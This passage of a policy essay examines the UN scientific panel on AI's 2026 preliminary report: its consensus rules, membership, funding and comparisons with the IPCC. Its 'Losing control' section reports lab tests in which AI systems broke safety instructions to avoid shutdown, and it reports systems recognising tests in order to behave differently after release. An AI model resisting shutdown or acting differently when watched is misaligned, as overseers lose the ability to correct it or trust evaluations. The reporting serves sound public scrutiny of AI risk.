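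The panel therefore passes the liberal test easily. The democratic test is harder to apply because the public can't choose or remove the panel's members. The Assembly appoints them and can reconsider the panel's mandate, but many of the governments in the Assembly don't answer to voters. Ressa said that 74 per cent of the world's people live under autocratic rule.

### A report in six weeks

The members elected their chairs at their first meeting on 3 March and gathered in Madrid in April. Ressa said at the launch, according to a UN transcript, that they wrote their preliminary report in "about a month and a half". Most had never worked together. On 19 June, Ressa and Bengio answered questions from the General Assembly, where governments were especially concerned about being left behind by the few countries that build advanced AI. Guterres sent the report to every government on 1 July, in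 time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

Such a varied group might have found it hard to agree. Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026) raised this concern in February. It also included a reply from Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, who pointed out that scientists from hostile countries had worked together during the Cold War. Ressa said afterwards that differences between nations hadn't been the hardest part. This is encouraging, but the panel has published no record of its discussions that would let anyone check Ressa's claim.

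### Losing control

The strongest warnings concern AI agents, systems that can plan and act towards a goal with little human oversight. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. A system that can do this might behave well during tests and differently after its release, which would make the usual safety checks unreliable.

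The members also worry that AI will speed up its own development. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code. On one set of research tasks, AI agents beat human researchers when the work took up to two hours but succeeded less often on tasks that took eight. Some forecasters expect AI's growing role in research to make progress faster, which would leave people less time to understand each system before the next one arrives.

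The panel concluded that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Its main example is misuse by people with little training. The best evidence comes from computer security, where Anthropic's Mythos model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. With the help of such models, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Attackers could use the same ability to break into systems not yet repaired.

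The members were more cautious about engineered pandemics, writing that AI is reducing the expertise needed to make a biological weapon but that the size of the danger is poorly understood. They also warned that a few companies and countries with control over AI could undermine democracy, a milder version of the lasting tyranny Caplan fears.

The laboratory results show that AI systems can resist being shut down in situations researchers have set up, but not how often this would happen in ordinary use or whether the resistance would succeed. The lack of a guarantee is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since engineers can't guarantee that a bridge will never fall. They can estimate how likely it is to fail, however, and nobody has an accepted way of doing this for an AI agent.

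The panel gives no probability of catastrophe and doesn't say whether "catastrophic" includes human extinction. It also leaves out autonomous weapons and the use of AI in controlling nuclear forces, because the General Assembly had excluded military AI. A government assessing the total risk from AI would need other sources on some of the most worrying possibilities.

### What consensus does to a warning

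Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said the most disputed claims needed the most evidence and negotiation, and the claims that remained were the minimum on which everyone agreed. But the text itself describes only a "broad consensus" and says that no member is expected to endorse every point. The panel hasn't explained how many members had to agree to include a sentence, or how many could block one.

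A rule that members must agree can make a panel's estimate much lower or vaguer. Suppose 10 of the 40 members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 per cent, 20 put it at 2 per cent and 10 put it at 20 per cent. All 40 could sign a statement that the chance is at least 0.1 per cent, but their average estimate is about 6 per cent, which is 60 times higher and might justify very different policies. They could also all sign a statement that the chance "may" be significant, but a minister would learn almost nothing from it.

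The difference between the panel's text and Bengio's remarks suggests that something like this happened. At the launch he said AI might design better AI, which would then design still better AI, and that some people in the industry thought this could be 18 months to two years away. He took no position on the date but warned that the world wasn't ready. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes his view that science can't rule out catastrophic harm from AI acting "on its own". The panel mentions the same feedback loop but gives no date and doesn't describe what a catastrophe from it would look like. Bengio may have been speaking more freely than a panel of 40 people can write, and his colleagues may have had good reasons to leave the dates out.

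The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body on which governments partly modelled the AI panel, has had the same problem. In 2007 it projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. These figures left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and Antarctica would flow much faster into the sea, because scientists didn't understand the process well enough to agree on a number. The IPCC said so, but readers could easily mistake 59 centimetres for the worst case. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in the journal Science that year that the emphasis on consensus had led the IPCC to neglect less likely but more dangerous outcomes.

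The IPCC later found a better way to handle unlikely disasters. In 2021 it gave a likely range for sea-level rise and added that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 couldn't be ruled out if emissions were very high, labelling this a low-confidence result. Governments approved the sentence, so a report that requires consensus can still include unlikely disasters. Experts who can't agree on a probability can still agree on the range of opinion and why it is so wide. In the invented example, all 40 members could sign a statement that their estimates ran from 0.1 to 20 per cent.

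#### Too much catastrophe or too little

Other critics think the panel gave catastrophe too much attention. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, asked why the panel had emphasised advanced AI and catastrophic risk while treating the harms and inequalities of existing systems in less depth. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Cremer and Kemp made a similar complaint about existential risk research.

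The criticism is only partly fair. Most of the text deals with harms that already exist, including sexual images of children, invasions of privacy and dangerous mistranslations. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, a translation system turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". But loss of control features prominently in the summary, and the panel doesn't explain how it ranked its subjects.

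Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its method, explain how it deals with minority views and state how strong the evidence is for each claim. The IPCC already states the strength of its evidence in a fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent. These changes would also help people who think the panel was too timid, because published disagreements would show whether most members were more or less worried than the text suggests. A fact forum of the kind Kantrowitz and Drexler wanted would go further by making opposing experts cross-examine each other in public.

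### Three ways to write a scientific assessment

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose second full edition came out in February 2026. The report grew out of the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio leads a team of independent writers, and a separate group of advisers comments on their work. Thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD may each nominate an adviser, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The text doesn't need the advisers' approval. Under the rules in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* (2024), the contributors try to reach a consensus but can record dissenting views if they fail.

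The IPCC gives governments much more power. They nominate authors and elect the bureau that selects them. The authors control the long chapters, but governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Secretary-General proposes 40 and the General Assembly appoints them | The chair leads the writers; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | Governments and other organisations nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them |
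| Who approves the text | The members | The chair, after taking advice | The authors write the chapters; governments approve the summary |
| What happens to disagreement | "Broad consensus", with no published threshold | Dissenting views can appear in the text | Authors state how confident they are; governments must agree on the summary |
| How often it reports | Every year, with briefs in between | About once a year, with shorter updates | Every six or seven years |

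Line-by-line approval lets governments remove material from a report's summary. In 2014 they removed figures from one IPCC summary that compared emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries, although the material stayed in the longer text. But a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later. According to the UN, the AI panel's findings don't need anyone's approval, so governments can't remove material this way, but they can say that they never accepted the findings.

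The International AI Safety Report probably has the best rules for warning about unlikely disasters, since a few dissenters can record their objections without weakening the main text. However, it gives formal advisory roles to experts from only 30 countries, while all 193 UN members had a vote on the panel. A government that had no part in writing a warning about AI may suspect that rich countries want to keep the technology for themselves.

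### Does political appointment weaken the panel?

The limit of two members per country gives the United States and China only 4 of the panel's 40 members, although the panel reports that institutions in those two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, or 88 per cent. A selection committee seeking the people who know most about the newest systems would probably have chosen more Americans and Chinese.

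But many experts from other countries have worked for American companies. With about 65 applicants for each place, Guterres could also insist on regional balance without accepting weak candidates. That balance brings in knowledge that a narrower group would miss, such as what happens when a clinic relies on a bad translation into Tigrinya. Political appointment means the panel loses some depth on the most advanced systems, but the Assembly's role also gives it a stronger claim to speak to every country than any private group of experts has.

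Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a group of 134 developing countries, gives a more detailed assessment in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published it three weeks before the panel reported. He argues that nobody trusts such a panel's science if governments are too closely involved, but that governments ignore it if they are shut out. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose supervisory role and more influence over nominations, while rich countries strongly opposed giving governments any means of influencing the panel.

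The negotiators settled for a vague resolution that didn't say how the panel should make its rules, whereas governments had jointly decided the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. Oweke thinks the AI panel could give governments a shared body of evidence, but only if it balances independence, expertise and political legitimacy. In his account, governments never agreed on a threshold for consensus, which helps to explain why the panel's is unclear.

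#### Companies and donors

Governments agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Oweke doubts that it can be, because four of its members have their main jobs at large American ones. Removing them would deprive the panel of knowledge about advanced AI that few academics have. Four people out of 40 would have little power in an ordinary vote, but under a strict consensus rule even one member could insist on softer wording. There is no evidence that any of the four did so, but without published rules outsiders cannot tell how much power they had.

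Members must disclose to the UN any financial or other interests that could affect their judgement, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. Tucker and colleagues want full public declarations and a committee that can exclude members from discussions in which they have a stake. They also point out that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on technology wealth) without saying how much each gave or on what conditions. They stress that this isn't evidence of capture. One of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the advisory group that proposed the panel, so she is unlikely to oppose it in principle.

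Their complaint about evidence is harder to fix. The panel criticised AI companies for testing their own systems and sharing only what they choose, but it relies partly on what the companies publish because it can't require them to disclose more. Some of its most important figures come from outside the companies. For example, its estimate of how quickly AI agents are improving comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, although METR depends on developers for early access to some of the models.

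### An annual report on a monthly technology

METR's figures also show why a yearly report may be too slow. The panel says the length of certain software tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that continued, the tasks would be 3.3 to 8 times as long after a year. Ressa admitted at the launch that the panel's numbers stopped in May, which already felt like a while ago.

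The US Department of Commerce had already acted without the panel's advice in June, when it ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reversed the order 18 days later. A journalist at the launch asked why the panel hadn't recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Bengio and Ressa replied that making recommendations wasn't their job. No annual report could have helped officials with a decision they had to make in days, but the panel could have told them beforehand which kinds of test were reliable.

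The panel plans to address the problem of speed by publishing thematic briefs between its annual reports and updating the General Assembly up to twice a year. The briefs will cover subjects including child safety, the environment and how well AI rules work. They will be quicker to produce, but Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny. The IPCC's long cycle gives outsiders time to find mistakes in its drafts. The AI panel has chosen to risk more mistakes so that its work is still useful when it appears, which is sensible if it corrects them openly.

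Publishing faster wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the panel can only summarise research that exists. Bengio said that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, so they describe systems that companies have since replaced. Governments need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, acting may be too late. The panel calls this an "evidence dilemma", and Bostrom made nearly the same argument about existential risk in 2002. The panel can't resolve the dilemma, but Bengio reasonably advises governments to choose policies that would work tolerably well whether AI stalls next month or keeps improving quickly.

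### After Geneva

No government has to respond to the panel. Under the resolution, the chairs of the Geneva meeting would summarize the discussion, and governments didn't have to agree on anything. Governments are due to negotiate "common understandings" on AI around the second Dialogue. According to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, informed by a new annual report. By October 2026 governments had had the first report for only three months, too little time to expect a law that could be traced to it.

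At the launch, an AFP reporter doubted that description would be enough. She said the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without much effect, and that many of its scientists had since begun to campaign for action. Bengio replied that people distort facts when they mix them with preferences, citing the political fights over the IPCC's summaries. He added that he and his colleagues were free to campaign outside the panel. Kantrowitz wanted the same division between facts and values.

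The members didn't keep to it completely. They wrote that the most urgent policy change was to regulate the systems that spread persuasive content instead of removing individual posts, which is effectively a recommendation. They also called a permanent UN forum for AI companies, governments and scientists "one promising option". The forum may be a good idea, but it is awkward for a UN panel to promote another UN body, just as it was awkward for the Global Priorities Project to suggest more reports from its own research centre.

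The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's mandate during a review of digital policy planned for 2027. The panel will publish its next report shortly before that review, which gives its members a reason to avoid offending too many of the governments that could decide whether it continues.
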